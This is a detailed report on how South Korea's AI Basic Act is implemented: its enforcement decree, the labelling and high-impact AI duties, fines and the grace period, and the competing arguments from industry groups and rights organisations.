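# Implementing South Korea's AI Basic Act: the enforcement decree and the dispute over it

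## What the Act requires and how the ministry wrote the detailed rules

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act (the Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust) in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. This made South Korea the second jurisdiction, after the European Union, with a comprehensive AI law (Yoo, 2026, *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*). Much of the Act promotes AI rather than regulating it, by giving the government a legal basis for supporting research, training data, start-ups and data centres. Lawmakers estimated that promotion makes up 80 to 90 per cent of the Act (Lee, 2026, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*). The duties on companies are in Articles 31 to 36 of the English version from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026). Those articles leave many thresholds,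 exceptions and procedures to the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which writes the detailed rules and also enforces them.

The duties apply to "AI business operators". The term covers developers, who build AI and provide it to others, and deployers, who offer a product or service that runs on another company's AI. *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), a note by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim on the ministry's transparency guideline, lists Naver and OpenAI as developers and Wrtn Technologies, which runs a writing service on existing models, as a deployer. Someone who makes a video with OpenAI's Sora is only a user, and users have no duties under these articles. Foreign companies that serve people in South Korea also count as operators. The Act does not cover AI used only for national defence or security.

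### Which texts bind

Korean regulation of this kind has four layers. The National Assembly passes the statute, and the president issues an enforcement decree that fills in what the statute leaves open; both are legally binding. The president signed the AI Basic Act's decree, Presidential Decree No. 36053, on 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026). Beneath the decree, the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) issues notices (*gosi*), which are rules on how to carry out a duty. A notice is binding only to the extent that the statute makes it so. For high-impact AI, the statute gives the notice little force, because Article 34(2) lets the minister set out the measures in a notice and recommend that companies follow them. The notice is nonetheless worded as an order, stating that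 operators "must" set up a risk management plan. Guidelines form the lowest layer. The ministry's guideline on the duties of high-impact operators, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, states that it has no legal force of its own and exists to help companies comply. Companies still have good reason to follow it, because the ministry also decides whom to investigate.

### Notice and labelling

Under Article 31, a company that offers a product or service using high-impact or generative AI must tell users so beforehand. It can do this in the contract, manual or terms of service, or on the screen. A company whose service generates text, images, sound or video must also label the output as AI-generated.

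The ways a company may label AI output depend on whether the output stays inside its service. MSIT explained the rule in a briefing on 21 January, when it announced the final decree. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* covers the briefing in detail. While the output stays inside the service, a logo or a message in the interface is enough. For example, a chatbot can show a notice before the conversation starts, and a game can tell players at login or mark its AI characters. Once a user can download or share the output, the company can either add a mark that people will notice, such as a visible or audible watermark, or tell the user in text or speech that AI made the content and put a machine-readable mark, such as metadata, in the file. With the second option, a person who receives the file from someone else may see no sign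 of its origin without software that reads the mark.

Companies cannot use the machine-readable option for deepfakes, which the rules treat as output that people would find hard to tell from reality. They must label deepfakes in a clearly recognisable way and consider the age and physical condition of their users. An animated webtoon that nobody would mistake for a recording can carry an invisible watermark. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), the final decree also waives all or part of both duties where the use of AI is obvious, for instance from the product's name, or where a company uses the AI only for its own internal business.

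### Safety duties for the largest models

Article 32 of the Act covers what this report calls high-performance AI. Under Article 24 of the final decree, a system must meet three conditions: its training used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), it applies cutting-edge technology, and its risks could widely and seriously affect people's fundamental rights. The compute figure is the total for all of training, so the English summaries that give it "per second" are wrong.

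The Ministry of Science and ICT's announcement of the draft, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), compares the threshold with California's, which is also 10²⁶, and the EU's, which is 10²⁵. The duty applies only to systems that meet all of the Korean conditions, so a dangerous model trained with less computing power is exempt, as is a huge one whose risks are not broad enough. A company whose system does qualify must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a risk management system, and send the results to the minister. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials regard this as the world's first legal safety duty for frontier AI. The notice explaining how to carry out the duty was still a draft in August 2026, when the software industry group BSA commented on it in *「인공지능 안전성 확보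 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026).

### High-impact AI, with a hiring tool as the example

High-impact AI is AI that may significantly affect life, safety or basic rights and that operates in a field on the Act's list. In the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the list has ten named fields:

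- energy supply
- drinking water
- health care services
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations or arrests
- judgments with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, "such as employment and loan assessments"
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checking who qualifies for a service
- the assessment of pupils in early childhood, elementary and secondary education

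An eleventh item lets the government add fields by decree. The item on rights and obligations is the most open to broad interpretation, since hiring and lending are only examples of what it covers.

Article 33 requires every operator to check whether a product falls into this class before offering it. Under MSIT's guideline, the company first checks whether the AI works in a listed field, then whether its effect there is serious enough. To judge the effect, it weighs how far the risk reaches, how severe and frequent it is, what happens if the system fails, and how much a human actually takes part.

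A lawyer at the Seoul firm Hwawoo, 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, applies the test to two tools that handle job applications. One corrects typing errors in a CV, and the other scores and ranks applicants. Both pass the first step because hiring is on the list. The business of the company using them is irrelevant, so a maker of car parts that screens applicants with AI is in the hiring field. Only the ranking tool passes the second step and counts as high-impact. It in effect decides who is rejected, so a fault or bias in it can deny people jobs without anyone reading their applications. The typo corrector assists a reader who still has to form a judgment, and a mistake does the applicant little harm.

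The ranking tool may still be high-impact even if a recruiter always makes the final choice. The vendor could argue otherwise with some support from MSIT, which announced in January that AI falls outside the class if humans intervene in the final decision, because people can then control it. 이 doubts that a signature is enough. If the recruiter simply copies the ranking, a human name on the approval form will hardly show that the tool lacks serious effect, and an interface with only an "approve" button may be evidence that the review was a formality. 이's reading fits the guideline better, since the second step is to assess how substantial the human part is. MSIT replaced the guideline's first version, of 22 January, with a revision a week later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released revised high-impact AI decision guidelines* (2026).

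A vendor that is still unsure whether its tool is high-impact can ask MSIT to confirm, but only after doing its own review. It applies online with a description of the product and an outline of the training data. The November draft of the decree gave the ministry 30 days to answer and allowed one 30-day extension if the ministry gave written reasons. The request is optional. A company that concludes its tool is high-impact can start meeting the duties without asking, and one that concludes the opposite should record why, because otherwise it could not prove that it did the check. A free help desk gives advice but does not decide whether a tool is high-impact.

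It is less clear whether the employer who buys the ranking tool has any duties of its own. The car-parts example suggests that it might. But a colleague at the same firm, 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, points out that using AI for internal work, such as summarising documents with a chatbot, does not by itself make a company a deployer. Screening outsiders is different from summarising documents, and the Act's definition of a deployer, someone who provides an AI product or service, does not settle whether such screening makes the employer one.

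### What operators of high-impact AI must do

Article 34 requires the operator to carry out plans for managing risk and protecting users, put people in charge of supervising the system, and keep documents proving it has done so. The operator must also be able to explain, as far as technically possible, the system's results, the main criteria behind them and its training data. For the ranking tool, this would mean telling applicants, or the employer on their behalf, which criteria affected a score.

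Article 27 of the decree requires the operator to post, on its website or at its premises, the main points of its risk and explanation plans and its user protection measures, along with the name and contact details of the people who supervise the system. It may leave out trade secrets. It must keep the evidence for five years.

Several provisions reduce these duties. A deployer does not have to repeat the first three measures (risk management, explanation and user protection) if the operator that supplied the system has already taken them and the deployer makes no major change to what the system does. Building a high-impact system on top of a general-purpose model is a major change, and a company that does so takes on the developer's duties. Compliance with certain other laws, such as the Digital Medical Products Act, counts as compliance with these measures. The Ministry of Science and ICT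 also interprets the measures leniently in its guideline, under which existing staff can take on the risk management role, supervision need not be constant, and detailed explanations are necessary only for results that materially affect someone's rights.

Deployers can ask a developer for the material they need, but the decree requires the developer only to make an effort to cooperate. Under Article 35, as quoted in the Ministry of Science and ICT's *인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인* (2026), operators of high-impact AI likewise "must make efforts" to assess its effect on fundamental rights before they offer it. Public bodies must give preference to products that have been assessed. The November draft used recruitment as an example, with job seekers as the affected group and sex discrimination as the harm to look for.

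### Foreign companies

Article 36 requires some operators without an address or office in South Korea to appoint a representative there, who submits safety results, requests confirmations and supports the company in its high-impact duties. A company has to appoint one if it meets any of three thresholds, which the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, converts into dollars:

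- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year

A smaller company also needs a representative if MSIT has fined it for ignoring an order to stop or correct a violation.

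### From first draft to final decree

MSIT announced on 15 January 2025 that it was drafting the decree, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2025), a week before the Act was promulgated. It planned to publish a draft by the end of June but missed that date. The first draft, with 34 provisions, appeared on 8 September, when the ministry presented it to the National AI Strategy Committee, which coordinates AI policy across the government. Drafts of the notices and guidelines followed on 17 September. Companies thus had about four months between the first full set of drafts and the day the duties began.

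The ministry took formal comments on a revised draft for 40 days, from 12 November to 22 December. The September draft had mentioned a guidance period before fines, and the revised draft came with a commitment to make that period at least one year. BSA had already commented in October, but it found duties in the revised draft that it had not seen before and wrote to the ministry about them in *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」 시행령(안)에 관한 의견서* (2025).

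On 24 December, two days after comments closed, MSIT named five issues that had drawn the most requests for change. MLex's *South Korea says AI Act enforcement decree to be finalized soon* (2025) lists them: who counts as an AI business and how duties differ by type of business; transparency; safety; the procedure for confirming high-impact AI; and the duties of those who operate it. These issues cover nearly every obligation in the decree. The ministry nevertheless announced only minor amendments and promised to work the main comments into the notices and guidelines. It rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves, as Yoo reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (2025). Any concessions to the commenters therefore went mostly into notices and guidelines, which the ministry can rewrite without a new decree, and the guidelines are not legally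 binding.

Even so, three differences between the November draft and the January rules are visible. Under the draft, a foreign company could need a representative because the ministry had demanded data from it after an incident. The final decree replaces that trigger with a fine for ignoring an order, which comes much later in a dispute. The announcement of the draft emphasized the compute threshold for high-performance AI and left room for further criteria, whereas the final rules list the three conditions, all of which must be met. The grace period covered fines in November and had been extended to investigations by January. The article numbers for company duties also moved up by one, so the transparency rules are Article 22 in commentary on the draft and Article 23 in the decree.

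### The ministry's case for "minimum regulation"

The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) describes its approach as the minimum necessary regulation. The reasoning is that the National Assembly had already made the duties law, so the ministry could not remove them, but it could reduce the cost of complying. If a duty is abstract, each company has to guess what will satisfy the regulator, and cautious companies will do more than they need to. Precise thresholds, listed exceptions and worked examples remove that guesswork while leaving the duty in place. Lenders, nuclear operators and medical device makers also already have their own regulators, whom the ministry consulted on the draft, and a second set of paperwork for the same risk would add to their costs without protecting anyone.

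Another argument for starting with light rules is that South Korea had almost no experience elsewhere to learn from when it wrote them, and the technology was changing quickly. Kim Kyung-man, MSIT's director general for AI policy, told reporters that the ministry was taking a path it had not taken before and was aiming for "the minimum baseline of global discussions", according to Digital Today. A government can tighten light rules once it sees where harm occurs. If it starts with strict rules, it may lose companies before it learns whether the rules prevent any harm, and those companies do not return when the rules are relaxed. MSIT can add exceptions by notice, and it has promised to collect opinions through its support desk and revise the guidelines as it goes.

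The argument about timing, unlike the one about precision and duplication, holds only if the ministry finds out where harm occurs. But its main source of information in the first year is a desk that advises companies. Companies will report how the rules burden them. An applicant rejected by a ranking tool has no reason to call the desk and may not know that the tool exists.

### Fines and the grace period

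The largest fine under the Act is 30 million won, about $20,000. Shin & Kim list two violations that lead directly to this fine: failing to tell users in advance that a service runs on high-impact or generative AI, and failing to appoint a domestic representative. If a company does not label its output or take the required measures for high-impact AI, MSIT must first issue a corrective order, and can fine the company only if it disobeys. Lee counts four offences with a penalty of up to 30 million won, but one of them, leaking sensitive information, applies to members of the AI committee rather than to companies.

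The grace period began on 22 January 2026 and lasts at least a year. It suspends fines and fact-finding investigations, in which MSIT can use Article 40 to demand material from a company and inspect it over a suspected violation. Shin & Kim say it also suspends corrective orders. That matters more than the pause in fines, because MSIT can penalise a company over labelling or high-impact AI only after issuing an order. During the grace period, MSIT does not normally begin an investigation, which is the first step towards an order.

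MSIT has kept an exception for cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations, which it will investigate. Whether it would also impose fines is less certain, because Digital Today and Shin & Kim report the exception for investigations only, while the International Trade Administration says it covers fines too. The ministry did not define a human rights violation for this purpose in its January announcement, so it has wide discretion over when to act.

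The duties have applied in full since 22 January 2026. The government has deferred only the sanctions, as 이 puts it in the column on high-impact AI. A company that ranks job applicants today without a risk management plan is breaking the law, even though MSIT will ordinarily only advise it. MSIT has set only a minimum length for this grace period, so ordinary enforcement can begin no earlier than 22 January 2027.

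## The case for delay and lighter duties

Companies and trade bodies have asked the government to postpone, narrow and clarify the Act's duties, often making all three requests in the same filing. Postponing or narrowing a duty usually reduces protection for the people whom the Act covers, whereas clarifying it can leave their protection unchanged.

### The attempt to postpone the duties

The campaign for delay began soon after the Assembly passed the Act. Park Seong-ho, chairman of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, told a National Assembly hearing on 25 February 2025 that the provisions promoting AI should take effect first and the regulatory ones should wait two to three years. Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* reports the reasoning that South Korea would be the first country to apply such a law in full, and that starting with the rules would burden the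 whole industry.

In April Hwang Jung-a of the Democratic Party, the largest party in the Assembly, proposed a bill with a group of other lawmakers to postpone Articles 31 to 35 by three years, to January 2029. Those articles contain every company duty except appointing a domestic representative. According to MLex's *Lawmakers propose delaying regulation measures in South Korea AI law* (2025), Hwang feared that premature rules would make the country miss its chance to become an AI power as global competition intensified. Venture Square's *Startup Alliance Holds Discussion on 'AI Era'* reports that, at a later discussion with the start-up organisation Startup Alliance, she compared early regulation to loading sandbags onto athletes who have just begun to train.

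The bill did not become law in time, and the articles took effect on schedule. Hwang's party had won the presidency in June 2025, and the new government kept the start date. Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the World's First AI Framework Act* reports that, at a roundtable on 6 January 2026, Hwang promised to keep listening to companies once the Act was in force and to improve it as needed.

Foreign trade bodies took the request to the ministry instead. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a Washington group representing large technology companies, most of them American, commented on the September 2025 draft. It asked MSIT to delay enforcement for at least six months and preferably a year, because the decree and 400 pages of guidance would not be final before December. BSA, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and SAP, went further in its December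 filing and asked the government to suspend Articles 31 to 36 themselves. It argued that companies would still be bound by the law during a pause in fines, so MSIT could demand documents, inspect offices and issue orders, and a company could lose confidential information and its reputation.

CCIA got the longer of the two periods it had asked for. BSA did not get the suspension it had asked for, but MSIT removed most of the practical objection in January by extending the grace period to cover investigations. The legal duty and the exception for serious harm both remain.

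BSA also pointed to the European Commission's proposal to postpone the EU's high-risk rules. The EU has since postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. South Korean operators of high-impact AI therefore came under their duties almost two years before their European counterparts, which supports the complaint that they have nobody to learn from. This argument better supports a delay of some months, long enough to read the final rules, than Hwang's three years. Companies do not need three years to start telling users that they are dealing with AI. A long suspension would also have produced no evidence about how the disputed rules work, because no company would have had to apply them.

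### Inspections after a single complaint

A single report or complaint is enough for MSIT to open an investigation under Article 40 and enter a company's offices. A concern at the February hearing was that a company could trigger an inspection of a competitor by making a false report.

MSIT responded in April 2025 by telling a meeting of small companies and start-ups that the decree might allow exceptions. The companies replied that without criteria, officials could interpret the exceptions as they liked. One start-up representative, quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*, said that a malicious complaint could destroy a firm without a legal team just by tying up staff and time it cannot spare.

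The November draft of the decree allowed MSIT to skip an investigation if it already had enough evidence, or if the complaint had an improper purpose, such as private gain or obstructing officials. The first exception does little for the company, since a ministry with enough evidence has no need to inspect. The second addresses the start-ups' fear, but BSA objected that the draft gave no test for recognising an improper complaint and no way to appeal. BSA wanted MSIT to investigate only on reasonable grounds and to enter premises only with a court's permission. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), asked for limits on what officials could request, so that they would see proof of compliance but never unrelated business data. ITIF is a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies and generally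 favours light regulation.

The suspension of investigations has only postponed this dispute. Article 40 is still in the Act, and once the grace period ends, a complaint can again lead to an inspection.

Clearer criteria would help complainants as well as companies. A job applicant rejected by a ranking tool has a private interest in complaining, so if MSIT read "private gain" broadly, it could turn away the people with the most reason to complain. A narrower wording, aimed at competitors who offer no evidence, would protect start-ups without excluding these applicants. The request for reasonable grounds is riskier. Few outsiders could meet a strict standard, because the evidence of how a tool treats applicants is usually inside the company.

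### How ready the start-ups were

The figure companies cite most often is that only 2 per cent of AI start-ups had a plan for complying. It comes from a Startup Alliance survey of 101 AI start-ups, published on 3 December 2025. Asia Business Daily's *98% of AI Startups "Unprepared for AI Basic Act"* reports that 2 per cent (two companies) said they had drawn up a plan and were preparing. Another 48.5 per cent (49 companies) said they did not know the details and were unprepared, and the same share said they knew of the law and had started work but had not done enough. The headline figure of 98 per cent "unprepared" combines these last two groups.

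The answers may also be older than the headline suggests. Asia Business Daily's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?*, from January 2026, dates the survey to December. But Startup Alliance had already published another report on 101 AI start-ups, 이's *스타트업이 기대하는 AI 정책 방향*, based on an online survey run through the business networking service Remember from 10 to 19 September 2025. Both reports probably draw on the same survey, since the sample sizes match, though neither confirms it. If so, most firms answered before MSIT published its draft guidelines on 17 September, and the 2 per cent measures early awareness. The September sample was not random and leaned towards better-funded companies, with 46 of the 101 having raised at least 5 billion won (about $3.3 million). Smaller firms may have been even less prepared.

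The survey's other answers are more useful for judging what the start-ups needed. Asked which provision restricted them most, 27.7 per cent chose the certification of reliability and safety, 23.8 per cent chose transparency about datasets, and only 15.8 per cent chose labelling. But certification under the Act is voluntary, as ITIF notes, and the duty to explain training data applies only to high-impact AI. About half the firms therefore chose something that the Act either does not require or requires of only some companies. These answers support the firms' most common complaint, which was that the standards were unclear.

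MSIT responded to unclear standards by issuing more written guidance. By January companies had some 420 pages of rules and guidelines to read, and MSIT released the guidelines only the day before the Act took effect. The only policy officer at one start-up, already in its third major funding round, told Asia Business Daily that reading them had nearly stopped all other work. Many smaller firms have no policy officer and were looking for law firms. The ministry's support desk was of limited help to them because they were reluctant to give the government internal documents and technical material.

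Jung Jooyeon of Startup Alliance said in the same article that, as a result, start-ups increasingly treat their products as high-impact from the development stage, in case they turn out to be. According to the start-up news site KoreaTechDesk, the official position in January was that only Level 4 self-driving vehicles, which need no human driver within set conditions, currently met the definition. If that holds, much of this caution protects nobody. A short, binding list of examples that do and do not count as high-impact would help these firms more than another guideline or a later start date.

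### Which systems the law should reach

ITIF objects first to the Act's definition of an AI system, which covers anything AI-based that infers predictions, recommendations or decisions with some degree of autonomy and adaptability. It fears that this includes statistical models in spreadsheets, and would cover only machine learning systems whose parameters are unknown to the provider or user. MSIT could not have made this change in the decree, because the definition is in the statute. The objection also overstates the burden, since the Act imposes duties only for systems that are generative, high-impact or above the compute threshold, which an ordinary sales forecast is not. A simple formula that scores loan applicants could be high-impact, and ITIF's wording would exempt it, even if it discriminated, because its maker knows how it works.

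All three Washington-connected filings criticize the compute threshold for high-performance AI. ITIF argues that computing power measures the resources a company used in training and is a poor guide to what the model does in use. Small adjustments after training can make a model far more capable with almost no extra computation. CCIA cites DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that it considers comparable to those the rule would cover but that falls below the threshold because its training used less computing power. CCIA thinks the rule would mainly affect American companies and might conflict with South Korea's trade commitments. BSA adds that the duty should apply to the underlying model, since hundreds of products can run on one model. CCIA wants the same change, because companies might otherwise have to repeat the risk assessment for every system built on that model.

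MSIT kept the threshold and kept applying it to systems, but it made one of the changes CCIA wanted if the threshold stayed. CCIA had asked it to move the conditions about cutting-edge technology and serious risk from a draft notice to the decree, where they would bind the ministry, and they are now in Article 24.

If DeepSeek-V3, CCIA's example, is as capable as the models above the compute threshold, a test based on capability would extend the law to cover it. The example therefore does not show that the duty should be lighter. ITIF proposes that the government's AI Safety Research Institute test models after release and publish the results. Such testing could find dangers that a compute threshold misses, but only after people have been exposed to them. Dropping the threshold before this testing exists would reduce protection.

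ITIF similarly argues that a company can complete the reviews, plans and assessments that Articles 33 to 35 call for without making its product any fairer. It would have each ministry set measurable results for AI in its own field and have the national standards institute design the tests. A regulator would learn more from comparing how often a hiring tool rejects equally qualified men and women than from reading a risk management plan. ITIF also wants higher penalties for repeated or systemic breaches, so its programme is not simply deregulation. The decree left the process duties in place, and the tests that would replace them have yet to be written. Until they are, the documents are the main record that an investigator could examine.

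### Developer or deployer

CCIA objects mainly that the term "AI business operator" does not clearly separate the developer of a model from the company that builds a service on it. It wanted the duties of notice, labelling, risk management and impact assessment to fall mainly on deployers, who decide where and how people encounter the AI. Developers would only have to make reasonable efforts to supply information. The argument is sound where harm depends on where and how the AI is used. It also suits CCIA's members, because a Korean start-up building on an American model would take over work that the model's developer is often better placed to do.

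MSIT partly accommodated CCIA. Its guideline treats a company that turns a general-purpose model into a high-impact system as the developer of that system, but notice and labelling duties still apply to both kinds of operator. BSA objected to a separate provision, which excuses a deployer from measures its supplier has already taken. It wanted a stricter rule, arguing that only the deployer sees the system in use and so only the deployer can supervise it there and record what happens. BSA also warned that it was unclear whether fine-tuning, or further training for a particular job, counts as a major change that ends the exemption, but MSIT kept it.

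Start-ups had raised the same problem over labels at the April 2025 meeting. A company that edits video with AI might have to inform the film producer, while the producer had no duty to inform the audience. The start-up also feared liability if the producer removed its mark. BSA proposed that whoever publishes realistic output should have the duty to label it, and that minor edits, such as blurring a number plate, should be exempt. It also asked MSIT to restore the September draft, under which a machine-readable mark was enough by itself. MSIT refused, and the final rules require a notice to the user as well.

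Lawmakers have since taken up parts of this. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes a July bill by Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party that would require developers to add the machine-readable mark and deployers to add the visible one. This would settle each party's duty while keeping both marks. Another July bill, by Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party, would exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, and AI-generated backgrounds. The exemption for backgrounds is harder to defend, because a false background can change what a picture appears to prove.

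### The Federation of Korean Industries' proposals

By October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries, the largest business lobby, was asking for changes to the duties instead of a later start. The federation, which represents the country's big conglomerates, sent 19 proposals to MSIT based on its members' comments. 박 (2026) sets out the main ones in *사내용 AI까지 규제?*.

The request on drug research would weaken public protection least. MSIT's guideline already excludes AI used as a research tool from the high-impact duties, but companies cannot tell whether that includes software for finding new drugs or predicting whether a compound is toxic. The federation wants the guideline to list preclinical toxicity prediction as exempt, and it wants a single office to give companies the health and drug regulators' views together. A drug would still have to pass human trials and get official approval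 before patients could buy it, so a clear answer would remove uncertainty with little effect on safety.

Narrowing the definition of generative AI would also do limited harm. The Act defines it as AI that imitates the structure and characteristics of its input data to produce output. The federation fears that this definition would require notices and labels even for models that only calculate a score or probability. It proposes limiting the term to AI meant to create text, pictures, video and similar content. People would lose the notice on some low-stakes recommendation tools, but companies that use AI to score borrowers would still have to disclose that the system is high-impact AI.

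The federation agrees with CCIA that a company that turns an ordinary business tool into a high-impact service should manage the risk it created. The guideline takes the same position, and writing it into binding rules would make it more secure. This would weaken protection only if the rules also released the original developer from explaining how the tool works.

The federation's first proposal concerns AI that companies build for their own staff. The decree already waives notice and labelling for purely internal use, but a conglomerate's affiliates are separate legal entities, so a tool they share may count as a service to outsiders. The federation wants such sharing treated as internal if it meets security and management conditions, and internal AI treated separately from commercial services unless it is high-impact. This is sensible for a shared translation tool but problematic for software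 that assigns shifts or rates employees, because the Act names employment only as an example and does not say how far the high-impact category extends beyond hiring. Unless MSIT settles that first, exempting internal AI could leave workers without protection from the systems used to manage them.

The federation's proposal on disclosure would both add and remove protection. Operators of high-impact AI must publish the main points of their safeguards, but the federation says they can reveal little because much of this is core technology. Deployers also struggle to get the information they need, because developers are only required to make an effort to cooperate. The federation would end general publication and require developers to give deployers their plans for risk management, explanation and user protection. This stronger obligation would help a bank or employer understand the tool it has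 bought, but it does not justify ending publication. The decree already lets companies withhold trade secrets, and the name and contact details of the person supervising a system are not core technology. Under the federation's plan, a rejected applicant would lose access to that contact and would receive none of the documents that developers give deployers.

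## The case that the law protects people too little

South Korean digital rights groups, unions and consumer organisations want the Act to impose stronger duties. They complain that the government treats AI as an industry to promote and does little for the people AI assesses or monitors. Four groups have led the campaign: Minbyun (Lawyers for a Democratic Society), the Institute for Digital Rights, the Digital Justice Network and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy.

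The groups won some changes before the Act passed. An earlier bill contained the principle "allow first, regulate later", which they opposed. In August 2023 the National Human Rights Commission, a state body, recommended deleting it, and lawmakers eventually did, as Park recounts in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026). Park, a law professor at Seoul National University and a member of the National AI Strategy Committee, shares some of the groups' criticisms, but instead of their remedy he would prefer separate rules for each sector.

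Chang Yeo-kyung, executive director of the Institute for Digital Rights, identifies two more gains in *'영향받는 자'의 권리* (2026), an interview with Kim Seong-yi of the People's Health Institute. The Act now provides for assessments of AI's effect on fundamental rights, and it defines an "affected person" as someone whose life, safety or rights an AI product significantly affects. Chang's main complaint is that the Act gives this person no specific protection.

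### What the groups and the Human Rights Commission asked for

In April 2025 civil society groups asked MSIT to widen the high-impact category, add safeguards and let people they had recommended take part in the drafting, according to MLex's *Enhance safeguards in AI law decrees, South Korea civil society groups demand* (2025). After MSIT published its September draft, the four leading groups called for "genuine and meaningful public consultation" in a statement.

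The Human Rights Commission intervened twice that year. On 1 September it urged the Speaker of the National Assembly to be cautious about Hwang's bill to postpone the company duties. MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* (2025) gives its reason, which was that the duties are needed for transparency and safety from the planning of a system through to its operation. On 21 December it sent MSIT an opinion on the November draft of the decree. Fifteen organisations, including the four groups, two unions and the Consumers Union of Korea, endorsed the opinion in *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations* (2025). By their account, the Commission asked MSIT to:

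- specify the high-impact fields in the decree, and include at least the systems that other countries ban, such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
- add protection for affected persons, such as job applicants, patients and loan applicants, to the duties of high-impact operators
- restrict the exclusion for defence and national security, and have the National AI Strategy Committee review what qualifies
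- lower the compute threshold for safety duties from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations
- make operators keep documents for ten years instead of five, and replace the duty to "make efforts" to cooperate with a duty to cooperate
- have impact assessments verify a system's intended purpose, require a new one before any major change in function, and let public bodies request the documents
- delete the exceptions to fact-finding investigations, because the Act had not authorised MSIT to create them by decree
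- give human rights experts a balanced share of seats on the Strategy Committee and a role in impact assessments and guidelines

MSIT refused the most concrete of these requests, and the final decree keeps the 10²⁶ threshold, the five-year period and the duty to make efforts. MSIT moved in the opposite direction on investigations, suspending nearly all of them for the grace period.

When MSIT published the November draft, it said the text reflected the views of civic groups as well as industry, according to Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. The fifteen organisations doubt this and point to the briefing MSIT held on 24 December, so soon after comments closed. They infer that the briefing was mainly for industry, but acknowledge that nobody has published what the participants discussed. What happened to the Commission's requests is better evidence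 for their complaint.

### Employers, hospitals and the people they assess

Chang thinks the Act's biggest flaw is how it treats organisations that use AI on people. In Chang's example, a global company develops a general-purpose model, a Korean company such as KT adapts it, and a hospital buys the result and uses it on patients. Under MSIT's rules, responsibility stops at KT and the hospital is only a "user", so a patient whom the AI misdiagnoses cannot use the Act to demand an explanation from the hospital. Chang says that when public bodies are asked why they rejected a job applicant, they already reply only that they bought the hiring tool from another company and that it gave the person a B.

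MSIT's guideline on high-impact AI supports Chang. It also means that, for MSIT's purposes, an employer that buys a tool to rank job applicants has no duties of its own under the Act. As Park explains, MSIT does not count a company as a deployer if it uses AI internally for its own business. The employer is the tool's user, and most of the vendor's duties are to users. The vendor must tell the employer that the product runs on AI (Article 31) and have a plan to protect the employer (Article 34), but it has no equivalent duty to the applicant. Only Article 35, on impact assessment, is about people's fundamental rights in general, and MSIT can neither issue an order nor impose a fine if operators ignore it.

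The applicant can cite the Act's basic principles. Under these, affected persons should receive clear and meaningful explanations of the main criteria behind an AI's results, within technical and reasonable limits, according to a summary in Pháp luật và Phát triển, a Vietnamese legal publication. Article 34 also requires a plan for explaining results but does not specify who should receive the explanation. An applicant could argue that the two provisions together create a right, but neither sets out how to claim it. Chang wants people to have three explicit rights: to know that an organisation is using AI on them, to hear an explanation and contest the result, and to refuse. Chang concedes that nobody has worked out how individuals could refuse in systems that process large numbers of people.

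MSIT left employers and hospitals out because, according to Park, it was concerned about burdening every industry at once. It partly makes up for this in its guideline on operators' duties, which advises vendors to design their protection plans with affected people in mind when the user is not the person affected. MSIT also recommends taking those people's views into account every three or six months. This advice is not binding, and vendors seldom have contact with the applicants their customers reject.

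No decree could have fixed the whole problem, because the statute itself uses the word "users". But the narrow reading of "deployer" comes from MSIT, in a guideline that courts need not follow. Park argues that the statutory definition fits hospitals and employers better than the resellers to whom MSIT applies it. Even if a court agreed, a hospital or employer would owe its duties to the people who receive its product or service. Patients clearly do, but it is doubtful that job applicants do.

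The National AI Strategy Committee has conceded much of this. In its action plan, finalized in February 2026, it told MSIT to amend the Act to protect "affected persons" instead of "users" and to clarify each party's duties along the supply chain. MSIT has formed a task force. The committee also told MSIT to lighten deployers' duties, particularly those that apply once a system is in use. An amended Act could therefore count a rejected job applicant as an affected person but still require little of the employer that used the system.

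The government has so far treated job seekers as people who lack access to AI. A January 2026 amendment guarantees "AI-vulnerable groups" a say in policy and defines them as people who have difficulty using AI products. In May, MSIT proposed adding job seekers, women returning to work, and farmers and fishers, as Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) explains. MSIT was concerned that these people have less access to expensive, powerful AI services. The definition does not take into account that AI may also decide whether a job seeker gets an interview.

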